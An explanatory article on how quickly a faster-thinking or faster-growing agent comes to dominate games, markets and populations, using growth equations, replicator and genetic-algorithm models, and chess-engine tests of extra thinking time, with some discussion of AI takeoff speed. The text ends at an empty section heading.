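# How fast a faster-thinking agent takes over in games and markets, and how interdependence changes the speed

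## What does it mean for one agent to be faster than another?

Simple models from the study of games, financial markets, economic growth and artificial intelligence (AI) can be used to estimate how soon the faster of two agents comes to dominate if they differ only in processing speed. In most of these models, several agents compete in one environment, one of them thinks, acts or grows faster than the others, and the model is used to calculate the time until that agent holds most of the wins, wealth or output. An agent can be a program, a person, a firm or a whole country. Its advantage in processing is the speed ratio, written s. With s = 10, an agent does in one hour what takes its rival ten.

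An agent takes over when its share of wins, wealth or output passes a stated threshold, such as 90%. The term doesn't imply force or bad intent. A supermarket chain that comes to sell 90% of a town's groceries has taken over in this sense. Takeover time is the time an agent takes to go from a stated starting share to the threshold. If the chain sold 10% of the town's groceries in 2010 and reached 90% in 2022, its takeover time was twelve years.

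AI forecasters care about takeover time because it affects how many winners to expect. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) quotes a mailing-list post by the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg about a workshop he had just attended. Some participants expected one winner because they thought AI systems would improve themselves faster than society could adapt. Others thought the process would be slow enough for several superintelligent agents to emerge. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, likewise suggests that a slower takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far stronger) may be easier to control but makes a world with several powerful agents more likely. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could fit a century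 of technological progress into a few years.

A fast takeoff doesn't necessarily produce a single winner, though. Two projects that take off in the same month may produce two strong agents, however fast they went, while a leader that always grows slightly faster than its rivals could end up alone after a century. The important comparison is between the takeover time and the time rivals and institutions need to respond.

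### Four kinds of speed

"Faster" can mean at least four things, and a model's answer depends heavily on which of them it assumes.

A faster agent may do more thinking before each decision. In a chess game with one minute per move, a program on a computer ten times as fast can examine roughly ten times as many positions before it moves, though it still moves only on its turn.

A faster agent may instead have shorter latency, the delay between an event and the agent's response. The control unit of a car's airbag decides whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. A unit that took a full second might reach the same decision, but too late to protect anyone.

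It may also take more actions per unit of time, as a faster surgeon operates on more patients in a day. Lastly, its wealth or capability may grow faster, for example by 20% a year while its rival's grows by 10%. The difference between the two rates is its growth advantage.

A fixed processing speed constrains thought per decision, decisions per hour and latency together. Suppose a program processes s = 12 times as fast as its rival and never pauses. It can give each decision twelve times as much processing, make twelve times as many decisions, or make three times as many decisions with four times as much processing for each. If k is the factor on thought per decision and a the factor on decisions per hour, then k × a = s, and the processing part of its latency is divided by a. Growth rate is not part of this tradeoff. Extra processing may raise it, but a fund that makes one good investment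 a year can grow faster than a fund that makes a thousand poor ones a day.

Thinking faster is different from thinking better or having more thinkers. Bostrom's book distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but faster, from a collective one, which consists of many smaller minds, and a quality one, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. Katja Grace's notes on the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, compare a baker who bakes a cake faster with one who bakes more cakes or better cakes. In another of her examples, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one person would.

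Running more copies of an agent speeds up only tasks that can be split into parts. One processor needs 1,023 additions in a row to add up 1,024 numbers, but enough processors, each adding a pair at a time, can finish in ten rounds. Computing the paths of three bodies that pull on one another can't be split this way because each step needs the result of the step before, so only a faster processor or a better method helps. Copies also carry skill with them. Loosemore points out that one AI system that had become a world expert could be copied to produce a whole team of collaborating experts at once, whereas human experts have to start from childhood.

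Confusing sequential speed with parallel capacity also greatly inflates speed ratios. A graphics chip ticks about a billion times a second and a synapse fires at most about a hundred times, but this does not mean that an AI system thinks ten million times as fast as a person. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), a language model at the time the essay was written carried out about 200 matrix multiplications in sequence. Each needed about 100 microseconds for the chip to run efficiently, so the model took 20 milliseconds per token and produced 50 tokens a second. The chip could serve many users during those 20 milliseconds, but this did not speed up any single line of thought. Newer hardware has made the figures obsolete, but the distinction still holds. The discussion below the essay adds that the ratio depends heavily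 on the task. At 50 tokens a second, a model wrote perhaps 20 times as fast as a quick typist, while computers multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times as fast as people do. A single value of s therefore applies only to a particular task.

### Subjective time

An agent that runs s times as fast as its surroundings goes through s units of subjective time for each unit of time outside. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so at a millionfold speed-up a subjective year takes about 30 seconds of outside time. The essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, uses a smaller speed-up from a Japanese cartoon, in which a year passes inside a room for each day outside, a speed ratio of 365.

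| Speed ratio | Outside time for one subjective year | Subjective length of one outside day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days | 10 days |
| 365 | 1 day | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 2.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | about 2,700 years |

The last column shows the drawback of speed, which is that a faster agent waits longer, in its own time, for events in the outside world. An agent with s = 1,000,000 waits about 2,700 years of its own time for the result of a one-day experiment.

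The arithmetic also helps to check claims about what speed alone would achieve. Loosemore imagines AI scientists a thousand times as capable as humans who get from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day, and assumes for the sake of argument that the whole factor of 1,000 is speed of thought. At that speed, they would have 2.7 subjective years in a day. Einstein left school in 1896 and published special relativity in 1905, so an Einstein thinking a thousand times faster would need a little over three days. This still supports Loosemore's point, but getting to relativity in one day would also take some improvement in the quality of thought.

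### Does a faster agent become more intelligent?

Marcus Hutter is a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of ideal intelligent agents. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he separates three cases, in which the agent speeds up, its environment speeds up, or both do.

If both agents speed up at the same rate, only the pace of their dealings changes. If there is no outside clock, the speedup has no net effect. People in a simulated world would notice nothing when its computers became faster, unless they could see the physical world, which would appear to slow down. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, repeats this observation for societies of AI systems close to an explosion in technology, where the only change they see may be that the physical world has almost stopped.

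Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing the agent down. The agent receives more information for each action it takes, so it can make better-informed decisions if it has enough processing power to use that information. Hutter gives the example of a worker whose colleagues are very slow to answer, and who would get more done if they answered faster.

The remaining case is a faster agent in an unchanged environment. The agent has more time to think about each observation, but it receives fewer observations per unit of its own subjective time. Hutter expects its decisions to improve, but he suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can extract from a fixed amount of information.

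Whether intelligence has risen in this last case depends on whose time is used to measure it. Per hour of the environment's time, the agent makes more intelligent decisions than before, but per hour of its own time, its decisions are better reasoned and less informed. Hutter sees no obvious reason to call one program more intelligent than another if both always give the same answers to the same questions and one gives them sooner. He adds that some worlds limit how intelligent an agent can be. In tic-tac-toe, a perfect player gains nothing from a millionfold speed-up. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but no computer can search the game to its end, so in practice extra speed keeps improving play.

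Chess points to the main difficulty in separating speed from quality. Many AI programs are "anytime" algorithms, which return better answers the longer they run, so extra speed improves their answers whenever there is a deadline. Hutter accepts that the boundary between speed and quality is hard to draw. Loosemore goes further and counts speed as one route to greater intelligence, arguing that even a human level of creativity would achieve more at a thousand times the rate. They are largely measuring different things, since Loosemore counts results per calendar year and Hutter's doubt is about what an agent could work out with unlimited time.

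Calendar time is the right measure for takeover because rivals share it. By this measure, Hutter's last case closely describes the contest, though he does not discuss the fact that the slower rival is part of the fast agent's environment. The fast agent has a lot of subjective time to study each of the rival's moves, but those moves arrive no sooner.

### Where speed runs out

*There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) also examines the case where computation speeds up but the rest of the world does not. Sandberg calls this time compression, a reduction in the time that a computing task requires. Like Hutter, he starts by observing that nothing would change if everything sped up equally. He then asks which parts of the world can still speed up.

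Processing could become much faster. Ordinary matter starts to break up above about 10^15 switching events per second, because the energy involved exceeds that of the chemical bonds. Sandberg puts computers roughly a factor of 100,000 below such limits. Better algorithms may add a similar speedup, but nobody can predict its size.

Communication has almost no room left to get faster. Signals in optical fibre already travel at about 70% of the speed of light, so no future cable can cut the delay over a given distance by more than about a third. Capacity can still grow, and the typical user's bandwidth has for years risen by about half annually, but more bandwidth does not make the first bit arrive sooner. Distance is therefore a serious problem for a very fast agent. A message from London to New York and back, some 11,000 kilometres by fibre, takes about 50 milliseconds, which is some fifteen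 subjective hours at s = 1,000,000. Fast computers also have to be small for their parts to stay synchronized, because light travels only about a foot in a nanosecond.

Sensing speed has a different limit. A sensor that samples more often catches less energy in each sample, so its readings are noisier. If a detector receives a million photons a second and samples a thousand times a second, each sample holds about 1,000 photons, with a chance variation of about 3%. At a million samples a second, each holds one photon on average, and the chance variation is as large as the signal. Physical action is slow as well, because motors and limbs take time to respond, and larger ones take longer.

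A fast decision may rest on very little data. Sandberg argues that once computing power is plentiful, the speed of decisions depends on how quickly information arrives, and an agent that acts earlier accepts more uncertainty. In standard statistics, the error of an estimate from independent observations falls with the square root of their number. If observations arrive at a steady rate, an agent that decides a hundred times sooner than its rival has a hundredth of the observations and ten times the error. Sandberg gives an example from 2013, when the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War of forty years earlier and oil prices jumped. Traders that stopped to check the message would have been too late to profit from the move.

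The benefits of speed grow unevenly, with a jump when an agent becomes fast enough to do a new task. In 2006, computers became fast enough to drive a car in natural surroundings, where decisions take seconds. Airbag electronics became fast enough for their task in the early 1970s, and most later gains in speed went into more sophisticated decisions. Doubling an agent's speed can therefore matter enormously or hardly at all, depending on whether it crosses such a threshold.

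### Interdependence and the intelligence explosion

So far the fast agent has faced only physics and a rival. Real agents also depend on one another. Interdependence means any link that makes one agent's or sector's progress depend on another's. Three kinds of link recur in the models.

Inputs are complementary when a task needs them together, so the slow ones limit what the fast ones can achieve. A program that designs a drug in an hour still has to wait for the clinical trial. Genewein and colleagues list such waiting as one of the basic limits on even superintelligent systems, because organisms and economies run in real time and nobody can yet simulate them precisely enough to skip the experiment. Sandberg notes that the slowest participant also sets the pace of a conversation, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mainly with one another. In his mailing-list post, he named several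 other inputs that might be the slowest, from investment to the speed of light.

Spillover is knowledge or technique that leaks from a leader to its rivals and helps them catch up. For example, a laboratory may spend a year finding a method that a competitor copies from the published paper in a month. Feedback between sectors is a loop in which progress in one area speeds progress in another. A carmaker that sells more self-driving cars collects more driving data, which improves the next model and sells more cars. The first two links tend to slow a takeover, while a feedback loop can speed it up if the leader keeps the gains to itself.

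An intelligence explosion is the special case in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that progress speeds itself up. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which much of the improvement starts to come from the AI itself, as the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* explain. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats the return on reinvestment as the central unknown, which is how much additional thinking a mind gains by using its thinking to develop larger brains, faster brains or better designs.

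One example is an earlier argument by Yudkowsky, which Hutter quotes. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. Each doubling still takes two years of work, but the researchers work twice as fast after each one. In calendar time, the doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years. Hutter expects physical law to stop the series well short of infinity. He calls the process a speed explosion because only computing power is certain to grow.

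## How long does a growth advantage take to become dominance?

A speed explosion needs growth that feeds on itself, but an agent can take over with a steady growth rate. Suppose agents A and B each grow exponentially at a constant rate, and A's rate is higher. Whether they grow in wealth, output or number of copies doesn't matter.

The easiest quantity to follow is the odds of A's share, p/(1 − p), where p is A's share of the total. A share of 90% means odds of 9, because A then has nine times as much as B. The odds equal A's size divided by B's, so they also grow exponentially, at a rate equal to A's growth advantage (A's growth rate minus B's). The takeover time follows directly:

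takeover time = ln(final odds / initial odds) / growth advantage

Suppose an agent owns 1% of the world's wealth and everyone else's wealth grows by 3% a year, compounded continuously. For the agent to reach 90%, the ratio of its wealth to everyone else's must rise from 1/99 to 9, a factor of 891, whose natural logarithm is 6.79. If speed multiplies the whole growth process, an agent with s = 10 earns, builds and reinvests ten times as fast, so its wealth grows by 30% a year. Its growth advantage is then 27 percentage points, and it reaches 90% in 6.79 / 0.27, or about 25 years. With s = 100, its wealth grows by 300% a year, which multiplies it by about 20 each year, and it reaches 90% in about 2.3 years. In practice, slow inputs would reduce the effective speed ratio and lengthen these times.

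| Speed ratio | Growth per year | Time from 1% to 90% | Same time in the agent's subjective years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.3% | 2,264 years | 2,490 |
| 2 | 6% | 226 years | 453 |
| 10 | 30% | 25 years | 252 |
| 100 | 300% | 2.3 years | 229 |
| 1,000 | 3,000% | 12 weeks | 227 |

Above s = 10, more speed shortens the takeover in calendar time but barely changes how long it takes in the agent's subjective time. The agent has to grow about 891-fold relative to everyone else, and at these speeds the others barely grow in the meantime, so it needs nearly the same total growth whatever its speed.

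The agent's share follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve. With s = 10, the agent needs about nine years to go from 1% to 10%, eight more to reach half and another eight to reach 90%. It gains only 0.3 percentage points in the first year but almost 7 points a year around the midpoint. Someone who watched only the share might think the agent had sped up, although its growth rate never changed.

The starting share matters little because takeover time depends on its logarithm. An agent that starts with a millionth of the world's wealth, a ten-thousandth of the share in the example, needs 59 years instead of 25. How fast everyone else grows matters much more. If they grew by 3% a day, the agent in the example, with the same tenfold speed advantage, would take over in 25 days.

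### When growth gets harder or easier with size

Constant growth rates are a special case. A larger agent may find further growth harder, because it has used up the best opportunities, or easier, because its size helps it to improve. A simple equation covers both possibilities:

growth per unit of time = s × size^φ

Here φ is the returns exponent. At φ = 0.5, an agent 100 times as large adds ten times as much per year, so its percentage growth is a tenth as high. At φ = 1.5, it adds 1,000 times as much, so its percentage growth is ten times as high. The slower agent has s = 1, and both agents start at size 1. If the world starts out growing by 3% a year, one unit of time is about 33 years.

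Biologists use this equation to model molecules that copy themselves. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (Karev and Koonin, 2013) gives its solution and repeats three older names for its outcomes, which depend on the exponent: "survival of everybody" below 1, "survival of the fittest" at 1, and "survival of the common" above 1.

With φ = 0.5 and s = 10, the faster agent's size is (1 + 5t)² and the slower one's is (1 + t/2)². The faster agent is 16 times as large at t = 1 and 72 times as large at t = 10. The ratio approaches but never exceeds 100, which corresponds to a 99% share, so the faster agent does take over. In general, the ratio approaches s^(1/(1 − φ)), whatever the starting sizes. With s = 2 and the same φ, the limit is only 4, or an 80% share, so the faster agent never reaches 90%. The limit rises steeply as φ approaches 1. At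 φ = 0.9, an agent with s = 2 ends up 1,024 times as large as its rival.

The ceiling on the fastest agent's share is lower when there are more rivals. Karev and Koonin give an example with 100 kinds of molecule, equally common at first, whose copying rates are evenly spaced from 0.01 to 1. With an exponent of 0.5, the fastest kind levels off at about 3% of the population. They also show that the final shares are the same when the total population cannot grow, so the ceiling also applies to contests in which one agent's gain is another's loss.

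At φ = 1, both agents grow exponentially and the ratio between them grows without limit. With s = 10, the ratio is e^(9t), which is about 8,100 at t = 1.

When φ is above 1, the faster agent's size goes to infinity in finite time. With φ = 1.5 and s = 10, its size is 1/(1 − 5t)², which diverges at t = 0.2. By then the slower agent has reached only 1.23. If the slower agent starts out growing 3% a year, t = 0.2 is less than seven years away. The equation must break down before then, but it may hold long enough for the faster agent to take over.

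| Returns exponent | Time from 50% to 90%, s = 2 | Time from 50% to 90%, s = 10 | Size ratio in the long run, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | 0.57 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.24 | grows exponentially |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.14 | diverges at t = 0.2 |

For a tenfold speed ratio, the exponent changes the time to reach 90% by only a factor of four, but for a twofold ratio it determines whether the agent takes over at all.

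These results assume that both agents have the same exponent. If they don't, the exponent eventually matters more than speed, so a takeover may not be permanent. Suppose the faster agent has s = 10 and an exponent of 0.5, while its rival has s = 1 and an exponent of 1. The faster agent holds 94% at t = 1.8, so by the usual threshold it has taken over. Its rival catches up at about t = 7.2 and holds about 90% by t = 10.

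A more realistic chemical model behaves similarly. In *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026) point out that "survival of everybody" partly results from a flaw in the simple equation. With an exponent below 1, the percentage growth rate becomes infinite as an agent's size approaches zero, so no agent can die out. In their model, growth slows because strands of the same kind stick together in pairs, and a paired strand can't replicate. Rare strands seldom meet a partner, so they grow almost exponentially at a finite rate, and the weakest kinds do go extinct. A kind that never pairs up in this way keeps growing exponentially and takes up every increase in the total concentration, so it can come to dominate even if it copies itself more slowly than the others.

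### Head starts

An agent has a head start if it begins larger than its rival but has the same speed. How that lead changes over time depends only on the exponent. Suppose one agent starts at size 2 and the other at size 1, both with s = 1.

With φ = 0.5, the leader is only 1.14 times as large as its rival by t = 10, and the ratio keeps falling towards 1. The leader might still seem to be pulling away, because the absolute gap grows from 1 to about 5 over the same period. With φ = 1, the leader stays exactly twice as large. With φ = 1.5, the leader's share of the combined total passes 90% at t = 1.1, and its size becomes infinite at t = 1.4, when its rival has reached about 12.

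Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applies this reasoning to national economies. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth rates keep rising, the leader ends up producing over 99% of world output. Forethought adds that to outgrow all the others combined, a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output when this phase begins.

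The argument depends on how long the acceleration lasts, particularly for small leads. At φ = 1.5, an agent with a 1% head start eventually passes a 90% share, but only after growing about 160,000-fold. If growth returns to a constant rate after a hundredfold increase, the lead will still be modest. An agent with a twofold head start needs only 23-fold growth to reach the same share.

The slower agent may also have a head start. Below an exponent of 1, the head start makes no difference in the long run. At 1, any speed advantage eventually overcomes any head start. In the world growing at 3%, an agent with s = 10 makes up a tenfold deficit in 8.5 years. Above 1, the faster agent wins only if s is greater than the head start raised to the power φ − 1. At φ = 1.5, an agent ten times as fast beats a rival that starts up to 100 times as large, while an agent twice as fast beats one that starts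 up to four times as large. An agent that is common enough at the start therefore beats a faster one, which explains the phrase "survival of the common".

### Takeover in evolving populations

Takeover time has an exact meaning in evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, scores them and fills the next generation mainly with copies and variations of the better ones. In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (1991), Goldberg and Deb calculated how quickly the best candidate would spread through copying alone. The takeover time is the number of generations it needs to go from one copy in a population of n to n − 1 copies.

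The share equation appears in their analysis of candidates that leave copies in proportion to their scores. Each kind's share of a fixed population changes exactly as it would if every kind grew exponentially without limit. If one candidate scores 1.5 times as high as all the others, the ratio of its copies to theirs grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation. It takes about 26 generations to go from 1 copy in a population of 200 to 199 copies.

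Many genetic algorithms use tournaments instead. The program draws a few candidates at random, copies the best of them, and repeats this until the next generation is full. While the best candidate is rare, the number of copies multiplies by the tournament size each generation. Goldberg and Deb find a takeover time of about (ln n + ln ln n) / ln(tournament size). With tournaments of two, takeover takes about 13 generations for 1,024 candidates and 24 for a million, and with tournaments of 16 it takes a quarter as long.

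Copying in proportion to scores can be far slower. If the scores of 1,024 candidates are evenly spaced, takeover requires about n ln n generations, or 7,100. The best candidate quickly eliminates the poor ones, but it displaces the runner-up slowly because its score is only 0.1% higher. With several rivals, takeover time therefore depends on the growth advantage over the strongest one. An agent ten times as fast as the average may still take very long to displace another that is almost as fast.

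All these figures assume that everyone competes with everyone. In many evolutionary programs, each candidate occupies a cell and competes only with its neighbours, so the best candidate can spread only at the edge of the area it holds. In *Modeling Selection Intensity for Toroidal Cellular Evolutionary Algorithms*, Giacobini, Alba and colleagues put 1,024 candidates on a 32 × 32 grid whose opposite edges join. With tournaments of two, takeover took 44 steps on average when all cells updated at once. Updating the cells one at a time, row by row, cut this to 22, because a good candidate could then spread through several cells in one step.

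Copies spread even more slowly around a ring. Tomassini (2005), in *Spatially Structured Evolutionary Algorithms*, gives the expected number of copies after t steps as 2 × p × t + 1, where p is the chance that a cell at the edge of the spread copies its better neighbour. With tournaments of two, p is 5/9, so filling a ring of 1,024 cells takes about 920 steps.

| Who competes | How copies increase at first | Returns exponent | Takeover time for 1,024 candidates |
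|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with everyone | exponentially | 1 | about 13 |
| Neighbours on a grid | with the square of time | 0.5 | 44 |
| Neighbours on a ring | in proportion to time | 0 | about 920 |

The exponents follow from geometry, because the edge of an area on a grid grows with the square root of the area, while a stretch of a ring always has two ends. Local competition is one reason a returns exponent can be below 1. For example, a supermarket chain that can open shops only near its existing warehouses expands at its edges, while an online seller can compete for every customer in the country from the first day.

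A larger advantage does not remove this limit. *Takeover times for a simple model of network infection* (Ottino-Löffler, Scott and Strogatz, 2017) studies a model from cancer biology in which a mutated cell never loses a place it has taken. At each step, the model picks a random cell and a random neighbour of that cell. If only the first is mutated, the mutation spreads to the second. On a ring of N cells, the mutation takes over in N(N − 1) steps on average. For 1,024 cells, that is 1,023 rounds of 1,024 steps, compared with about 15 rounds when every cell borders every other.

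When everyone is connected, most of the delay and luck come at the start and end, because the model rarely selects the one mutated cell at first or the last normal cells near the end. Two identical agents could therefore have quite different takeover times, depending on their luck while they are still small.

A few long-distance links greatly reduce the delay. *Influence of Topological Features on Spatially-Structured Evolutionary Algorithms Dynamics* (De Felice, Meloni and Panzieri, 2012) compares networks of 10,000 candidates. In a ring where each candidate has four neighbours, the average path between two candidates is 1,250 links long. Redirecting one link in a thousand to a random place reduces this to 286, and redirecting one in a hundred reduces it to 46. Tomassini finds that networks with a few such shortcuts behave much like fully mixed populations, and that takeover is faster still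 if the best candidate starts at a highly connected point. Slow spread also has a benefit, since De Felice and colleagues found that networks with long paths preserved more solutions when a problem had several equally good ones.

Population genetics has a similar result. A beneficial gene variant that spreads through a large, well-mixed population takes about 2 ln(α)/α to take over, where α measures the strength of selection. *The fixation time of a strongly beneficial allele in a structured population* (Greven, Pokalyuk and colleagues, 2016) shows that in a population divided into colonies, the time also depends on how often individuals migrate between them.

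### Evidence on increasing returns

Whether a real economy could have an exponent above 1 is more controversial. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010) reviews models of extremely rapid technological change. His firmest conclusion is that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. He also concludes that growth would probably become extremely rapid if skilled minds, human or artificial, became cheap to copy.

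The threshold is very sharp. The roboticist Hans Moravec tried equations in which growth only slightly exceeds proportionality. If size X grows at the rate (1 + ln X) × X, it increases extremely fast but is finite at every date, whereas squaring the logarithm makes X infinite in finite time. An economy can also cross the threshold when no single input does. In one model Sandberg describes, research uses both existing knowledge and capital, and growth can explode if their exponents add to more than 1.

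Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, applied the idea to AI. In his model, the research community consists of a fixed number of humans and a growing number of machines with roughly human ability. Money buys more machines, and the price of computing falls faster as the community grows. At first, computing power per dollar doubles every four years. If spending is enough to double the community in the first year, the model diverges after between four and five years. With a tenth of the spending, this takes about eleven years. With a hundredth, it takes a little over 21 years, which is less than five times as long as with full spending.

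Sandberg cites the economists Hakenes and Irmen, who reject such models on principle. They argue that knowledge can't become infinite in finite time and can't have started from zero at a finite date in the past. In their model, only an exponent of exactly 1 satisfies both conditions. Sandberg replies that a model need not hold forever to be useful. Newton's theory of gravity also produces infinities, and they only show where the theory stops applying. This seems right for takeover, where the equation only has to hold until one agent has 90%.

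The historical record is mixed on whether growth is exponential or faster. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people, so the number of people added each year is proportional to the square of population. World population fit this curve for a long time but has fallen below it since about 1970. The economist Robin Hanson fitted world output over two million years with three periods of roughly constant growth rates. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. If this is correct, growth was proportional to output (an exponent of 1) for most of history, with rare jumps to a much higher rate.

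World output has grown much faster in recent centuries than it did over most of the past 10,000 years, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) explains this difference by how population responded to output. For most of history, higher output led to more people, more capital and better technology, so all the inputs to growth increased together. Then birth rates fell as countries became richer, and extra output no longer led to more people. If AI systems could do the work of people, extra output could again lead to more workers, and the returns exponent might rise above 1.

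## How much does extra thinking time help in turn-based games?

The growth models assume that an agent ten times as fast gets ten times as much done. Turn-based games show how much speed helps when an agent can use it only for thinking. A chess program can play thousands of games against a copy of itself that has twice as long to think, which measures the advantage of speed alone. In these tests the copy with more time reliably scores better, but each further doubling usually adds less.

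### From ratings to results

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the formula for the stronger player's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, explains that a 400-point rating lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. A rating lead is therefore a logarithm of odds, like the numerator in the takeover formula. A player needs a lead of 382 points to score 90%.

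Suppose each doubling of speed adds g points. An agent that thinks s times as fast as its opponent then leads by g × log2(s) points, which makes its odds s^(g/120). At 120 points per doubling, the odds equal the speed ratio, so an agent ten times as fast has odds of ten to one. At 60 points, the odds equal the square root of the speed ratio, so the same agent has odds of about three to one.

| Points per doubling | Expected score at s = 10 | Speed ratio needed to score 90% |
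|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.87 | 14 |
| 60 | 0.76 | 82 |
| 40 | 0.68 | 750 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 560,000 |

Chess programmers often assume that each doubling of thinking time adds 50 to 70 Elo points. At that rate, a player that thinks ten times faster than an otherwise equal opponent would gain 166 to 233 points, for an expected score of 0.72 to 0.79.

Also unlike growth models, every game starts from the same position. A player with a fixed speed advantage has the same expected score in its thousandth game as in its first, so it passes the 90% threshold immediately or never. A takeover can happen over years only if the gap in strength grows.

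### What a doubling is worth

A chess program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves, and the number of positions multiplies with each further half-move (a move by one player). Multiplying the program's speed therefore only adds to the depth it can reach. In Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of tests by the developers of the strongest chess program, Stockfish 18 examined 0.8 million positions from the starting position to reach a depth of 20 half-moves and 8 million to reach 30, so a tenfold speedup added ten half-moves. Each extra half-move also helps less as depth increases. In matches between copies set to neighbouring depths, going from 7 to 8 added 191 points, while going from 17 to 18 added only 52.

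Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, tested a much smaller program, a neural network trained on games against itself for two and a half days. The network played 100-game matches against an older Stockfish, with different limits on how many lines of play it could search before each move. It rated 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. Each doubling of searches added 141 points on average over the first tenfold increase, 57 over the second and 41 over the third. Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points, so only the drop from 141 to 57 is clear.

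The Stockfish developers ran far larger tests. They gave Stockfish 14 (2021) up to eight times as much time as Stockfish 17 (2024) and played about 72,000 games at each setting. The gain from extra time is how much the older version's result improved compared with a match at equal times.

| Time per player before the increase | Openings | Gain from eight times the time | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
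| 10 seconds | one side starts with an advantage | 183 | 61 |
| 10 seconds | balanced | 123 | 41 |
| 60 seconds | one side starts with an advantage | 118 | 39 |
| 60 seconds | balanced | 64 | 21 |

Players also received a small amount of extra time per move and played each opening twice with colours swapped. At these rates, a tenfold speed advantage is worth 71 to 202 points, or an expected score of 0.60 to 0.76. The lower figure comes from games lasting only a few minutes, so it may still be too high for serious tournament play.

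Older tests show the same decline in the gain from each doubling. *Doubling of time control* matched the program Komodo 9.3 against itself, with one side given twice the time, for 3,000 games at each step. The Chessprogramming wiki credits this test to Andreas Strangmüller and dates it to 2016. The first doubling added 144 points and the eighth added 51. All eight together, a 256-fold speedup, added 766. In similar tests of Stockfish 9 in 2018, reported in rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, a doubling added 109 points when the slower side had 15 seconds for 40 moves and 45 points when it had 20 minutes, though the 20-minute match had only 100 games.

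Extra processors help almost as much as extra time. In an older test by the Stockfish developers, a copy with eight times the time led the ordinary copy by 218 points, while one with eight processor threads led by 179. Tree search divides fairly well because different processors can examine different moves.

There is less evidence for Go. In 2016, Google DeepMind reported that its program AlphaGo won 77% of its games when running on 176 graphics chips against a version running on eight. That is a gain of 210 Elo points from 22 times as much hardware, or about 47 points per doubling, which is within the range for chess.

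### The ceiling

Part of the decline comes from draws. According to rebel13.nl, about a third of the games in a large database of human chess ended in draws, but 89% did in five finals of a leading computer championship. If 89% of games are drawn, even a player who wins all the others scores only 55.5%.

Draws can hide a very one-sided contest. In the test where one copy of Stockfish had eight times as much time as the other, it won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434. It scored only 78% of the available points but won 99% of the games that had a winner, so it had taken over by share of wins but not by share of points.

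The Stockfish developers therefore also use a measure that ignores pairs of games that end level. In their matches between versions 14 and 17, giving the older version eight times as much time multiplied its ratio of won to lost pairs by 85 to 105 in ten-second games and by 37 to 51 in one-minute games. On this measure, the choice of openings makes little difference, but the gain from speed still falls as games get longer. Draws explain why speed looks so much less valuable with balanced openings, but they don't fully explain why it is less valuable in longer games.

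Results from a chess variant with few draws support this. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) tested a program called Obscuro against itself, with 10,000 games for each doubling of its time. The copy with twice the time scored 56.4% when it had an eighth of a second per move and 52.3% when it had 16 seconds, so its advantage fell from 45 Elo points to 16. Only about 16% of the slowest games were drawn. The eight doublings together gained about 240 points, less than a third of Komodo's total for the same 256-fold speedup. Hidden information is probably one reason for the smaller gain, because thinking longer doesn't reveal where the opponent's pieces are.

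In ordinary chess, a player that never makes a losing mistake can't improve its result against a perfect opponent. In the *Doubling of time control* discussion, Kai Laskos extrapolated from Komodo's results and estimated that it would reach this point at a rating of about 3,700 to 3,800, some 440 to 540 points above the strongest setting tested. Further doublings of thinking time would then gain nothing, and Komodo would draw every game against itself. A simpler calculation puts the remaining gain at about 320 points, assuming each doubling continues to add about 14% less than the one before.

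Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, suggests that top chess programs already gain almost nothing from doubled speed. The Stockfish tests show that this is too strong a claim for one-minute games, though it may be nearly right for games lasting hours. Blass expects extra speed to still help in a version of chess without draws or on a larger board. Another participant in the same discussion points out that nearly perfect play limits the value of extra time in any game. A harder game just gives programs more room to improve before they reach that limit.

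### Thinking before the game

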